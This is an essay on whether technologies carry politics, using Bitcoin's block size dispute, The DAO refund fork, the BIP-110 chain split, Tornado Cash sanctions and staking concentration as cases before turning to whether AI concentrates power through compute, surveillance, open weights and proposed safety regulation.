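Bitcoin's software originally limited each block to one megabyte. If a typical payment takes up about 400 bytes, the whole network can process around four payments a second under that limit. Raising the limit allows more payments but also gives every node more data to download, check and store.

| Limit per block | Payments per second | New data per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 4 | 53 GB |
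| 2 MB | 8 | 105 GB |
| 8 MB | 33 | 420 GB |
| 256 MB | 1,067 | 13,500 GB |

In August 2015 Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, released a rival program, Bitcoin XT. It would raise the limit to eight megabytes if miners marked at least 75 per cent of the latest 1,000 blocks as supporting the change. The limit would then double every two years, reaching 256 megabytes after a decade. Gregory Maxwell, one of the developers who shared control of the official code, objected that home computers could not keep up and a few large operators would end up running the network. Both sides said they were keeping Bitcoin open to ordinary people, but Andresen and Hearn meant keeping payments affordable, while Maxwell meant letting people check the ledger for themselves.

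Popular Bitcoin websites soon banned some of XT's supporters, and attackers flooded several services that supported it with traffic. Few people adopted the program, and Hearn left Bitcoin development. XT's backers abandoned it in January 2016, but other proposals for larger blocks followed.

In May 2017 more than fifty companies, including miners with over 80 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power, agreed to double the block size limit and to adopt SegWit, a separate change that moved signatures to another part of the block. SegWit made room for more payments without forcing everyone to upgrade. Many users wanted SegWit but not the doubling, and some of them installed software that would reject blocks from miners who had not signalled support for SegWit by 1 August. The miners adopted SegWit, but in November the companies called off the doubling because they had not won enough support for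 it. Some advocates of larger blocks had already left on 1 August to start their own ledger, Bitcoin Cash, with a limit of eight megabytes. Everyone who held bitcoin at that moment received the same number of coins on the new ledger.

No group could decide alone. The developers could not prevent the split, and miners with most of the computing power could not make users' nodes accept blocks that were too large.

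The block size limit is a good example of Winner's first claim, since a rival design existed and it is clear who wanted each one. Small blocks favoured people who ran their own nodes, while large blocks favoured businesses and people who made small payments and didn't want to pay high fees for space. Bitcoin Cash provides only partial evidence about the effects of larger blocks. Its blocks have mostly stayed far below their limit, so it hasn't shown whether home computers could keep up with years of full blocks.

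### The DAO

In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a smart contract called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It was an investment fund without managers, whose members would vote on which projects to support. But the program sent out money before recording the withdrawal. On 17 June somebody used a second program to repeatedly request the same withdrawal before The DAO updated the balance, which moved about 3.6 million ether to an account the attacker controlled.

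Under The DAO's published terms, the code took priority over any description of it. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that taking the money was therefore legitimate. This argument is hard to fault under the strict version of "code is law". The investors replied that they had agreed to join a fund, not to give their money to whoever found a programming mistake.

The program's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Developers wrote an update that would move the ether to a new contract, from which the investors could claim refunds. In an informal vote weighted by how many coins each voter held, about 87 per cent favoured the update, but voters held only about one-twentieth of all ether. The vote was not binding. *Machine politics* (Rennie, 2022) explains that the people who run Ethereum's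 nodes effectively choose between versions of the ledger by updating their software or refusing to. On 20 July most of them updated. A minority kept the old rules and balances, and their ledger became Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money.

Ethereum's majority had thus overruled a contract that had run exactly as written. The update restored the money by ordering one exceptional transfer, without changing any general rule about who may withdraw what. A legislature that passed an act to return one group's losses would face questions about favouritism. Other people had also lost ether to faulty contracts, but The DAO's investors held a large share of all ether and included many people close to the project.

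Rennie sees a "machine culture" in Ethereum, formed as nodes check one another's work and exclude those that cheat, and thinks it may need protection from human politics. She takes up an imaginary case from Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, in which a political crisis in 2034 leaves Brazil with two rival digital currencies. Ethereum's block producers have taken on the job of reporting exchange rates, so they have to decide which currency is the real one, and the ledger splits over the answer. Buterin's warning against taking on such jobs is sensible, and a ledger can avoid some conflicts by not reporting on outside events. But the conflict over The DAO began inside Ethereum, with a mistake in a program, and the people running the nodes had to decide whether to let the result stand.

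Courts have shown little sympathy for the "code is law" defence. A Maryland man accused of stealing $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance argued that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with its code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). A Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict him of fraud and money laundering (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*).

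### Pictures in the ledger

Bitcoin's ledger can store pictures and text as well as payments, and from 2023 people used it this way on a large scale. Critics called this spam that pushed up fees and forced every node operator to store other people's pictures. Defenders answered that anyone who pays the fee may use the space, and that nobody should judge what a payment is for.

In October 2025, Bitcoin Core, the program most nodes run, raised its default limit on one kind of data field from 83 bytes to 100,000. Its developers argued that people were already getting around the old limit, sometimes in ways that burdened nodes more. Many opponents switched to Bitcoin Knots, a version maintained by Luke Dashjr that has stricter filters.

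Switching to Knots did not keep the data out of the blockchain. Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Core vs Alternative Implementations Explained* (2026) distinguishes relay policies, which each node applies to the messages it passes on, from consensus rules, which determine whether a block is valid. A Knots node can refuse to relay a picture, but it will still accept a block that contains one. The sender needs only a few nodes with looser relay policies, or a way to send the picture directly to a miner.

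So opponents tried to change the consensus rules. *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (Faridi, 2026) explains that their proposal, BIP-110, would have temporarily limited non-financial data. Unlike an increase in block size, which loosens the rules, this change would have tightened them. Older software accepts blocks that meet a stricter standard, so if most miners comply, the whole network follows the new rule. If most refuse, the nodes that enforce it split from the rest of the network. BIP-110's supporters used the tactic that had worked for SegWit by setting a date after which their nodes would reject any block whose miner had not signalled support.

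The miners gave way in 2017, but SegWit already had the support of most of Core's developers and many large businesses. BIP-110 had no comparable support. On 8 August 2026 nearly all miners ignored the deadline, and the ledger split. According to Dashjr's *Draft BIP*, the side enforcing BIP-110 kept about 0.15 per cent of the computing power. With so few miners left, the next adjustment of the mining difficulty, normally made every two weeks, would have been about 25 years away. Their chain added eight blocks in roughly three weeks, a period in which the majority's chain would be expected to add about 3,000.

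At the end of August the minority switched to a mining method that existing Bitcoin machines cannot perform. Dashjr says the departed miners could otherwise have come back and overwhelmed the chain at any time. He has since submitted the new rules as a draft standard for Bitcoin. He maintains that his side never left Bitcoin, that the miners made invalid blocks, and that what most people now call Bitcoin is an "altcoin", which he names "Spamcoin".

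Nodes usually settle conflicts by following the chain with more work, but that rule cannot settle this one because it applies only among valid blocks, and the two sides disagree about which blocks are valid. Dashjr is right under the rules his nodes enforce, as the majority is under Core's. Exchanges, shops and other users decide which ledger is called Bitcoin, and they have overwhelmingly stayed with the majority.

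### Tornado Cash

The sharpest conflict between a ledger and a government was over Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as one ether, along with a mathematical fingerprint of a secret. Later the user can withdraw one ether to a new address by proving that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which deposit. All deposits in a pool are the same size, so an observer cannot match them to withdrawals by amount. A pool hides each user better as more people use it.

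On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it had helped launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) recounts that the sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it and that six users sued. Some of them wanted privacy for lawful payments, while the Treasury wanted to stop thieves, including North Korean hackers, from hiding stolen money.

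The Treasury could not switch the contracts off, because their developers had given up the power to change them. It hardly needed to, because most use stopped even though the contracts kept running as before. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) examined deposits and withdrawals on three ledgers and found that use fell by more than 90 per cent on each within a month. Ethereum users had been making more than 3,800 deposits a week. A general market slump could explain some of the decline, but hardly so large a fall on three ledgers at once. The largest pools emptied fastest, and each person who left made the pools less private for those who stayed.

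Some of Ethereum's block producers also began leaving out payments involving the sanctioned addresses. Most producers bought ready-made blocks through intermediaries called relays, and *SoK* (2022) found that some relays refused to pass on such payments. According to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023), relays that promised to comply with the sanctions at first supplied more than 80 per cent of relayed blocks, though their share later fell. All of these relays let some sanctioned payments through, but many fewer than other relays did.

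Even perfect filtering by that many producers would mostly have delayed payments. Suppose four blocks in five leave a payment out. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, so the payment waits on average five blocks, or one minute. The chance that it is still waiting after twenty blocks is 0.8²⁰, about 1 per cent. Keeping it out altogether would have required a majority of producers to refuse to build on any block that contained it, which Ethereum's producers did not do. BIP-110's supporters later took the equivalent step against data in Bitcoin, but they lacked a majority and cut themselves off from the majority's chain.

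In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, ruled for the users. Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court held the unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions laws. According to *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, the court reasoned that nobody could control the contracts or exclude others from using them. BCLP adds that this reasoning would probably not protect a network whose organisers had kept some control. The developers' decision to give up control therefore had a legal effect as well as a technical one, but it also meant that nobody could have corrected a mistake like the one in The DAO.

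The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but Cristodaro and colleagues found little recovery by June. The ruling did not protect the developers either. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Prosecutors could not try the contracts, so they concentrated on the people who had built a business around them, which included a website that most users relied on.

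### Politics that the code left out

Winner would easily recognise the politics in Bitcoin's one-megabyte block size limit. The limit affected whose payments were worth carrying and who could afford to check them. People fought over it as they would over a law, by lobbying, holding conferences, signing agreements and silencing opponents. Unlike a law, though, it had no agreed procedure for amendment. Nakamoto had specified how nodes should choose between two competing blocks, but not how people should resolve a disagreement about the rules for blocks.

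Leaving a ledger's code alone when its users disagree is also a decision, with winners and losers. Keeping Bitcoin's one-megabyte block size limit suited Maxwell, and leaving The DAO's balances unchanged would have suited the attacker. Strict believers in "code is law" overlook this when they blame such disagreements on a lack of resolve and say they would disappear if people left the code alone.

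A ledger's designers can include a procedure for changing its rules. On Tezos, a ledger launched in 2018, people with coins at stake vote on updates, and the software installs the ones they approve. This makes the decision more orderly, though it gives more votes to people with more coins. The vote still can't bind people who reject the result, because they can keep running the old program.

Here ledgers differ from Engels's cotton mill, where everyone had to keep the same hours, because users who lose an argument about a ledger can split off and run it under their own rules. Defenders of blockchains reply that this right to fork is a political safeguard, and a better one than most citizens have. Someone who loses an election cannot keep the old government, but the minority in 2016 kept the old Ethereum and their coins. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished voice (complaint and persuasion)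 from exit (leaving for something else). In the defenders' view, easy exit makes voice less necessary, because a majority that abuses its position will lose members.

How well the safeguard works depends on how hard it is to leave. Users can easily copy the program and the past record, but they can't make everyone else join them. Bitcoin Cash began with the same owners and history as Bitcoin, yet its coins have since sold for a small fraction of the price because fewer people want them. Small tomato growers in California could likewise keep picking by hand, but the canneries had refitted their plants for the harvester's crop.

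Users who split from a ledger also have trouble keeping its security. The BIP-110 chain could hardly add blocks until its supporters changed the mining method and made the first new block about four million times easier to find. The chain could then grow, but a chain that requires less work also costs less to rewrite. Attackers took advantage of Ethereum Classic's small size in January 2019 and again in August 2020, when they gained most of its computing power and rewrote recent payments.

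Leaving can also endanger a person's coins on the other ledger. Suppose Ana has a coin on each ledger after a split and pays Ben on the smaller one. Ben can copy her signed message to the larger ledger and collect her coin there too, unless the new software makes payments on the two ledgers distinguishable. Programmers call this safeguard replay protection, and Faridi warned in August that the BIP-110 chain lacked it. Experts know how to separate their coins before paying, but a person who has never heard of the dispute may not.

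Some assets can be redeemed on only one ledger after a split. Many people use Ethereum to hold digital dollars, which a company promises to exchange for real ones. A split copies each balance onto both ledgers, but the company still has only one set of real dollars. When Ethereum changed from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022, the issuers of the two largest such currencies announced beforehand that they would honour only the coins on the new version. Anyone who stayed on the old version on principle would have held worthless copies. People who invest in bitcoin through a fund have even less choice, because they don't hold the keys.

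Leaving does protect the users who are able to do it. Opponents of the refund did not have to accept it, and advocates of large blocks got to try them. But the threat of leaving restrains a majority only if losing those users would hurt it. The companies that wanted to double Bitcoin's block size gave up because they feared losing too many users. In August 2026, the miners who ignored BIP-110 lost only about 1/700 of the network's computing power, so they had little reason to bargain.

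## Do blockchains spread power and does AI concentrate it?

People who value the right to leave a ledger usually believe that ledgers spread power among their users, and some also believe that AI concentrates it. Peter Thiel, an investor who helped found PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, expressed both beliefs at a debate hosted by Stanford in January 2018, when he said, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist" (Stanford, 2018).

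Thiel gave his reasons in a 2019 talk, which Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel* (2021) transcribes. He called AI communist because it is centralised and the computer "knows more about you, than you know about yourself", and added that Communist China loves AI and dislikes cryptocurrency. But he also recalled that in 1969 people expected a few giant computers to run everything, in 1999 they expected the internet to break up central power, and by 2019 they had returned to the first forecast. People had made opposite predictions about computers within thirty years, which is a reason to distrust the next one. Thiel ended by saying that the outcome depends on human agency.

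Taken literally, Thiel's slogan applies Winner's second claim to the external conditions of both technologies: a society that adopts ledgers gets dispersed power, and one that adopts AI gets centralized power. Thiel did not say whether the technologies require these arrangements or only suit them, or how well the technology has to perform.

### Machines, owners and deciders

"Decentralised" can mean that a ledger runs on many machines, that many people own those machines, or that many people decide what the machines do. A network can run on many machines without many people owning or controlling them. Rehak (2024), in *A trustless society*, points out that if one person controls 90 per cent of a network's computers, the network is still technically distributed, but power in it is concentrated.

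Even counting owners can mislead, because one hosting company could switch off many nodes that belong to different owners. Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, found that 56 per cent of Bitcoin's nodes and 28 per cent of Ethereum's were on networks that provide hosting services.

### Why miners form pools

Bitcoin pays whoever finds a block, so a small miner's income is mostly a matter of luck. Suppose Ana buys a machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put the speed of the whole network at about 960 million trillion guesses a second in autumn 2026. Miners find about 52,560 blocks a year, so Ana can expect to find

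52,560 × 200 trillion ÷ 960 million trillion ≈ 0.011 blocks a year,

or one every 91 years. At the price Hashrate Index gave, that block would pay nearly $270,000. But she has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing in her first ten years, and the electricity bill arrives every month.

If she joins a mining pool, the same machine earns about $8 a day before fees. All members work on blocks that pay the pool. They prove their effort by sending in results that would have met an easier target, and the operator divides the income accordingly. The operator usually assembles the block too, and so chooses which payments go into it.

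Large pools have steadier incomes. If a pool expects N blocks in some period, luck typically moves the result up or down by about √N. A pool with a quarter of the computing power expects 36 blocks a day, give or take 6, or 17 per cent. A pool with one per cent expects 1.44, give or take 1.2, or 83 per cent. Over a month, however, the small pool expects 43 blocks, and the variation falls to 15 per cent. A miner who can wait a month therefore has little need for a giant pool. Many miners prefer not to wait, and some operators pay for every near miss whether or not the pool finds a block. Those operators cover the losses from bad luck themselves, which is easier with large reserves.

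Large miners can also negotiate cheaper electricity and buy machines in bulk. They waste less work, too, because a miner can start building on its own block immediately, while others must wait to hear of it. Gencer and colleagues found that the top four miners generally had fewer blocks discarded, relative to their computing power, than smaller miners did. The Bitcoin comparison is rough because it is based on only 124 discarded blocks.

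Gencer and colleagues also recorded who found the blocks over ten months from July 2016. In Bitcoin, eight miners or pools held more than half the mining power throughout, and 16 held 90 per cent. Ethereum, which then also used proof of work, was slightly more concentrated, and its top three miners held 61 per cent on average. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) uses the labels that pools leave in their blocks to show that Bitcoin mining has become more concentrated since.

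| Share of Bitcoin's blocks | Largest pool | Four largest together |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 (Gencer and colleagues) | 21% at most in any week | More than 53% |
| April 2025 (b10c) | 30% | About 74% |
| Autumn 2026 (Hashrate Index) | 27% | 74% |

The labels probably understate the concentration. b10c, a pseudonymous Bitcoin developer, reports that several smaller pools send their members nearly the same blocks as AntPool, the second-largest pool, and appear to be passing on its work under their own names. If these pools are counted as part of AntPool, six operators assembled more than 95 per cent of blocks. If the same pools were still doing this in autumn 2026, AntPool's share was about 32 per cent instead of 21, which would make it the largest.

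Gencer and colleagues concluded that a committee of 20 could be more decentralised than mining while using far fewer resources. Their figures support the comparison, but somebody has to choose the committee's members, and Nakamoto designed Bitcoin to work without anyone making that choice.

A member who dislikes a pool's operator can point her machine at another pool within minutes, which advocates regard as a check on operators. Gencer and colleagues doubted it, because mining pools had passed half of Bitcoin's computing power on three occasions and their members had not disbanded them. Members also find it hard to tell when an operator is leaving payments out. A better answer is to let members assemble their own blocks, so that small miners can share income, as they need to, without letting the operator choose the payments. OCEAN, a pool with about 3 per cent of the blocks in autumn 2026,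 makes this possible.

### What proof of stake changes

Since 2022 Ethereum has used proof of stake. Anyone who locks up at least 32 ether can run a validator, a program that proposes and votes on blocks. The software picks proposers at random in proportion to their stake and pays validators for the votes they cast every six or seven minutes. Cheap electricity gives almost no advantage. Income is fairly steady even for someone with a single validator, so the main reason for mining pools has nearly disappeared.

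People still pool their coins, for other reasons. Most people don't have 32 ether, or don't want to keep a computer online day and night. They may also want to sell their coins without waiting for the software to release them. Lido, the largest staking service, accepts any amount and gives depositors a token they can sell at any time.

Newcomers can also find it harder to challenge established stakers than established miners, because a new staker needs existing holders to sell, while a new miner buys equipment from a manufacturer. If everyone who stakes earns the same rate and restakes the rewards, their relative shares never change.

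Validators held 35.9 per cent of all ether at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A single company, BitMine, had staked more than 5.22 million ether by November (NewsBTC, *BitMine Reports 6.06M ETH Holdings, With More Than 5.22M Staked*, 2026), about 12 per cent of the validators' September total. The exchange Coinbase had a similar share early in the year. It has promised to stay below 30 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *In Q1, Coinbase staked 4.5 million ETH*, but Ethereum's rules don't enforce that limit.

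Lido's share fell from 32.5 per cent in May 2022 to 20.7 per cent in June 2026, according to the research firm Four Pillars, although the amount of ether in Lido more than doubled. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with its validator operators, welcomed the decline. He was more worried about Coinbase, Kraken and Binance, exchanges that together hold about 30 per cent and run most of their validators themselves. A group with more than a third could stop the network from making payments final.

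Shannon has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the figures partly support him. Lido spreads its validators among some 700 operators. Only 34 of them run about 88 per cent of those validators, so the total overstates how widely Lido spreads control. Even so, if those 34 had equal shares, each would control only about half a per cent of all staked ether.

| | Machines | Who owns the machines or coins | Who chooses the payments in a block |
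|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Bitcoin pool | Many, in many places | The pool's members | The operator |
| Coinbase's staking service | Validators in five countries and territories | Mostly its customers | Coinbase |
| Lido | Validators run by about 700 operators | Its depositors | The operators, under rules set by votes of Lido's token holders |

### The veil of decentralisation

The American law professor Angela Walch argued in *Deconstructing "Decentralization"* (2019) that calling a blockchain decentralized obscures who holds power over it. In one of her examples, a few developers learned in September 2018 of a bug in Bitcoin's main software that would have let a miner create more coins than the schedule allowed. They released a fix that they described only as preventing crashes, and disclosed the coin-creation flaw after enough miners had installed it.

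Their secrecy was sensible, since an announcement would have invited someone to exploit the mistake. But it also meant that a handful of people, none of them formally appointed, decided for every holder what the public could safely know. They briefly took command of Bitcoin, as Engels said someone must on a ship in danger.

In 2018 an official at the American securities regulator suggested that a currency might escape securities law once its network was "sufficiently decentralized". Walch compared this to the legal veil that protects a company's shareholders from its debts. If everyone agrees that nobody runs a network, nobody owes its users any care, even when particular people can change its program or leave out payments. Her argument means that a regulator should ask who can do what, and under which circumstances, before relying on the word "decentralized", though it doesn't show that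 ledgers are as centralised as banks.

### Ledgers run by companies and states

A company can control a ledger even if it is built from matching copies and linked blocks. Ishmaev (2025), in *Ethics of Blockchain Technologies*, distinguishes permissionless systems, which anyone can join, from permissioned ones, in which a trusted authority decides who may take part. In 2018 the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a permissioned ledger for tracking containers, but closed it within five years because too few companies in the industry would cooperate. In 2019 Facebook announced its own currency, Libra, with a ledger to be run by a group of invited companies, and abandoned it after governments objected. Schneider, in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance*, notes that China and Russia tried to establish their own cryptocurrencies while banning much of what they did not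 control.

These projects refute the strict form of the second claim for ledgers in general. A ledger can keep matching records under a company, a consortium or a one-party state, so whether it disperses power depends mostly on its design. TradeLens and Libra failed because they lacked support from businesses or governments, not because one authority couldn't run them, so their failures aren't evidence for the claim.

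The claim is stronger if we hold a ledger to a higher standard and require it to carry any valid payment, even when the most powerful participant wants to stop it. The ledger then needs block producers whom that participant doesn't control. This is nearly true by definition, because the standard already demands dispersed power, but it is still useful to know how little dispersal is enough. On Ethereum, a minority of block producers could keep sanctioned payments moving, as long as the majority accepted their blocks.

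### The case for open ledgers

Advocates of blockchains can make a stronger case from the limits on miners' power than from the number of machines. A bank can freeze an account and a government can cancel a banknote, but a mining pool with a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power can only leave payments out of its own blocks. It can't spend anyone else's coins or create more than the rules allow. The few people who run large pools therefore have much less power than the few who run large banks.

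Ishmaev emphasises people to whom blockchains matter a great deal, such as refugees who have used cryptocurrencies to keep their property when they fled. People in countries with high inflation have saved in digital dollars, although those depend on a company that can usually freeze them. As an example of the risks of central systems, Ishmaev describes how Chinese authorities used Covid health passes in 2022 to restrict the movement of protesters. Some depositors who had come to protest against their banks found that their health codes had turned red. Authorities can't use a system to single people out in this way if it doesn't identify its users.

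Hope and Ludlow (2025), in *Farewell to Westphalia*, want to extend this protection to government. They describe how a notary's office in Mexico once kept the only record of who owned a property, so a bribed or frightened official could take somebody's house by altering one document. Thousands of matching copies would make such an alteration obvious. They argue that ledgers could let people govern themselves cooperatively, about as efficiently as a central authority would but without the corruption that comes with one.

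The notary example shows both what a ledger can do and its limits. Rehak objects that a ledger can preserve a statement about the physical world without making it true. If the official enters a forged deed, everyone will have a matching copy of the forgery. And if the ledger lists one family as the owner of a house while another is living in it, a court and a police force still have to decide what to do. Hope and Ludlow allow for some of this in a chapter on the limits of blockchain governance, which includes a section titled "Nothing is 100% decentralised".

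### What payments leave out

Schneider admires much of what ledgers have achieved but has a different objection. Ledger designers steer people with rewards and penalties, and he thinks a community that governs itself only this way loses other abilities it needs. He interviewed participants in 13 projects and took part in several himself during the boom of 2020 and 2021.

One of his examples is Kleros, a system of paid jurors on Ethereum. A betting market had asked whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 election, and the question reached Kleros that December. The jurors put down deposits and stood to earn money by giving the answer most other jurors gave. They did not deliberate, and they got it right, but the answer was obvious. If the question were whether a rule is fair, the same incentive would reward a juror for guessing the majority's opinion and penalise one who thought the majority mistaken.

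Schneider also worries that voting by coins gives power to the rich. Companies also give more votes to larger shareholders, but they operate under laws made by governments in which each citizen has one vote. A ledger that relies on payments at every level has no such democratic layer above it. Its decisions also tend to leave out harm to outsiders, such as pollution from generating electricity for mining, because outsiders have no coins to vote with.

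The lack of names makes this hard to fix. Under quadratic voting, one of the remedies Schneider discusses, a person who wants n votes pays n² coins, so 100 coins buy only 10 votes. But someone who spreads the 100 coins over 100 invented identities gets 100 votes, which restores the advantage of the rich. Schneider thinks designers may eventually find a good way to identify unique people. Until then, he recommends surrounding the payments with ordinary politics, for instance by setting up a project as a co-operative with one vote per member. That would make the project somewhat less open, since a co-operative has to know who its members are.

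### Data, computing and surveillance

Chris Dixon makes a more careful version of Thiel's comparison in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*. He expects AI, if left unchecked, to favour companies with large amounts of data and capital, and hopes blockchains will counter this. That hope suits his business, since he invests in blockchain companies, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on it.

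Mark MacCarthy applied Winner's thesis to data in *The politics of machine-learning algorithms* (The Jordan Times, 2018). He called learning algorithms "inherently political" because they predict better with more data, which gives organisations that use them a reason to record more and more about people. He expected this to erode privacy and make Western societies more like China's. The incentive is real, but machine learning does not always require data about people. A fraud score needs claimants' records, but the program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. MacCarthy also wrote that governments and companies could protect parts of life from data collection and make algorithms balance accuracy against fairness. If they can, much of the politics comes from how people design and regulate the systems, which is Winner's first claim.

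The amount of computing that AI requires is a stronger argument that it concentrates power. Training one of the best models takes vast data centres, which few companies or states can pay for. Whoever trains the model also makes the early decisions about its data, raters and rules. But the strength of this argument depends on how well a model must perform. Only a few organisations can have one of the best models, because "best" is a comparison, though many more can have one that translates a contract well.

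AI also makes surveillance possible with fewer people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informers, and the work depended on their willingness to listen, read and report. Software can now search calls, messages and camera footage without so many people, which removes much of the risk of disobedience that Mumford described. In this use, AI is strongly compatible with central power because rulers no longer need as many willing helpers. Democracies can still forbid their police to use it, which suggests that the technology makes mass surveillance easier but not unavoidable.

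Recent events have weakened Thiel's evidence about China. The best models that anyone can download now come from Chinese companies, while the American government has become a large owner of bitcoin. The slogan can be reconciled with both facts, since a one-party state can tolerate open models abroad and censor chatbots at home, and a government can own bitcoin without giving up any power, but a slogan that fits all of this predicts very little.

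### Open models and falling costs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model, alter it and keep it even if the developer later withdraws it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon's open model passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

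AI prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

This is good evidence that using AI does not require a central owner. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. But the distinction between machines, owners and deciders still applies. The largest open models have about a trillion weights, which need around a terabyte of memory at one byte each, so most people will have to rent a computer to run one. Few organisations can train such a model from scratch, and those that publish their weights may stop. Users could keep the old version, much as a minority can keep an old ledger,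 but it would fall further behind newer models every month.

Cheaper AI also doesn't necessarily make people more equal. In the early 1980s, many enthusiasts expected home computers to strengthen democracy by giving everyone information. Winner coined the word "mythinformation" for their nearly religious faith that this would happen automatically, and used it as the title of a chapter in *The Whale and the Reactor*. He argued there that people who already had money and organisation would gain most from computers, and that owning one no more made a citizen a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider made someone a match for the US Air Force.

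Winner underestimated what people would do with networked computers, which have helped small groups to publish, organise and embarrass governments. His main point still holds, because power is partly relative. If the price of AI falls 13-fold for everyone, a citizen can do much more than before, but so can an agency with a budget a million times larger. Low prices keep people from having no access to AI at all, but do little for someone whose landlord, employer or government can afford far more of it.

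### Does dangerous AI need tight custody?

The other argument for central control starts from danger, as Winner's argument about the bomb did. Suppose a model could guide an untrained person through making a weapon that kills thousands. Once its weights were public, nobody could recall them. If no defence would work in time, keeping people safe would require keeping the weights from almost everyone. Few people would accept less safety in exchange for wider access, so tight control of the weights would be about as close to a practical requirement as the bomb's chain of command.

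Custody would also affect people outside the laboratory. Guarding one model does not stop someone else from training another, so governments would have to watch anyone with enough computing power, much as they watch anyone who handles plutonium. They might not be able to keep this up. Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of running models, but if the cost of building a dangerous one fell as fast, an ability that cost $100 million at first would cost about $600,000 two years later. The price of plutonium has never fallen nearly that fast. Tight custody might therefore allow time to prepare defences without giving governments the lasting control they have over warheads.

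The argument for limiting control of AI to a few people also depends on what a particular model can do. A model that writes advertising doesn't need to be guarded, and a company that describes all its products as potential weapons has a convenient reason to keep them closed. Even where the danger is real, the argument supports checks on whoever controls the model at least as strongly as it supports limiting control to a few people, because those people could misuse it too.

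This is now disputed in American politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law requiring the companies that build the most advanced models to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry has turned the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

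Sacks's charge about who gains from AI rules deserves an answer. If testing a model cost $20 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a new one might give up. But a rule can favour large companies and still be necessary, as is probably true of airline safety rules. To support his charge, Sacks would need to identify a rule that keeps people equally safe and burdens newcomers less, such as free testing by a public office. Amodei would need to show that lighter rules fall short of a safety standard that the public, and not only Anthropic, has reason to accept.

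Unlike the bomb's chain of command, the plan divides authority among companies, evaluators and the government. It would still give officials a power over research that they don't have now, and a bad government could abuse it. The waiting period looks least like capture, because it would slow down whichever company was ahead and give its rivals, including those that publish their weights, time to catch up. For the same reason, it would do less for safety if companies beyond the reach of American law did not also wait.
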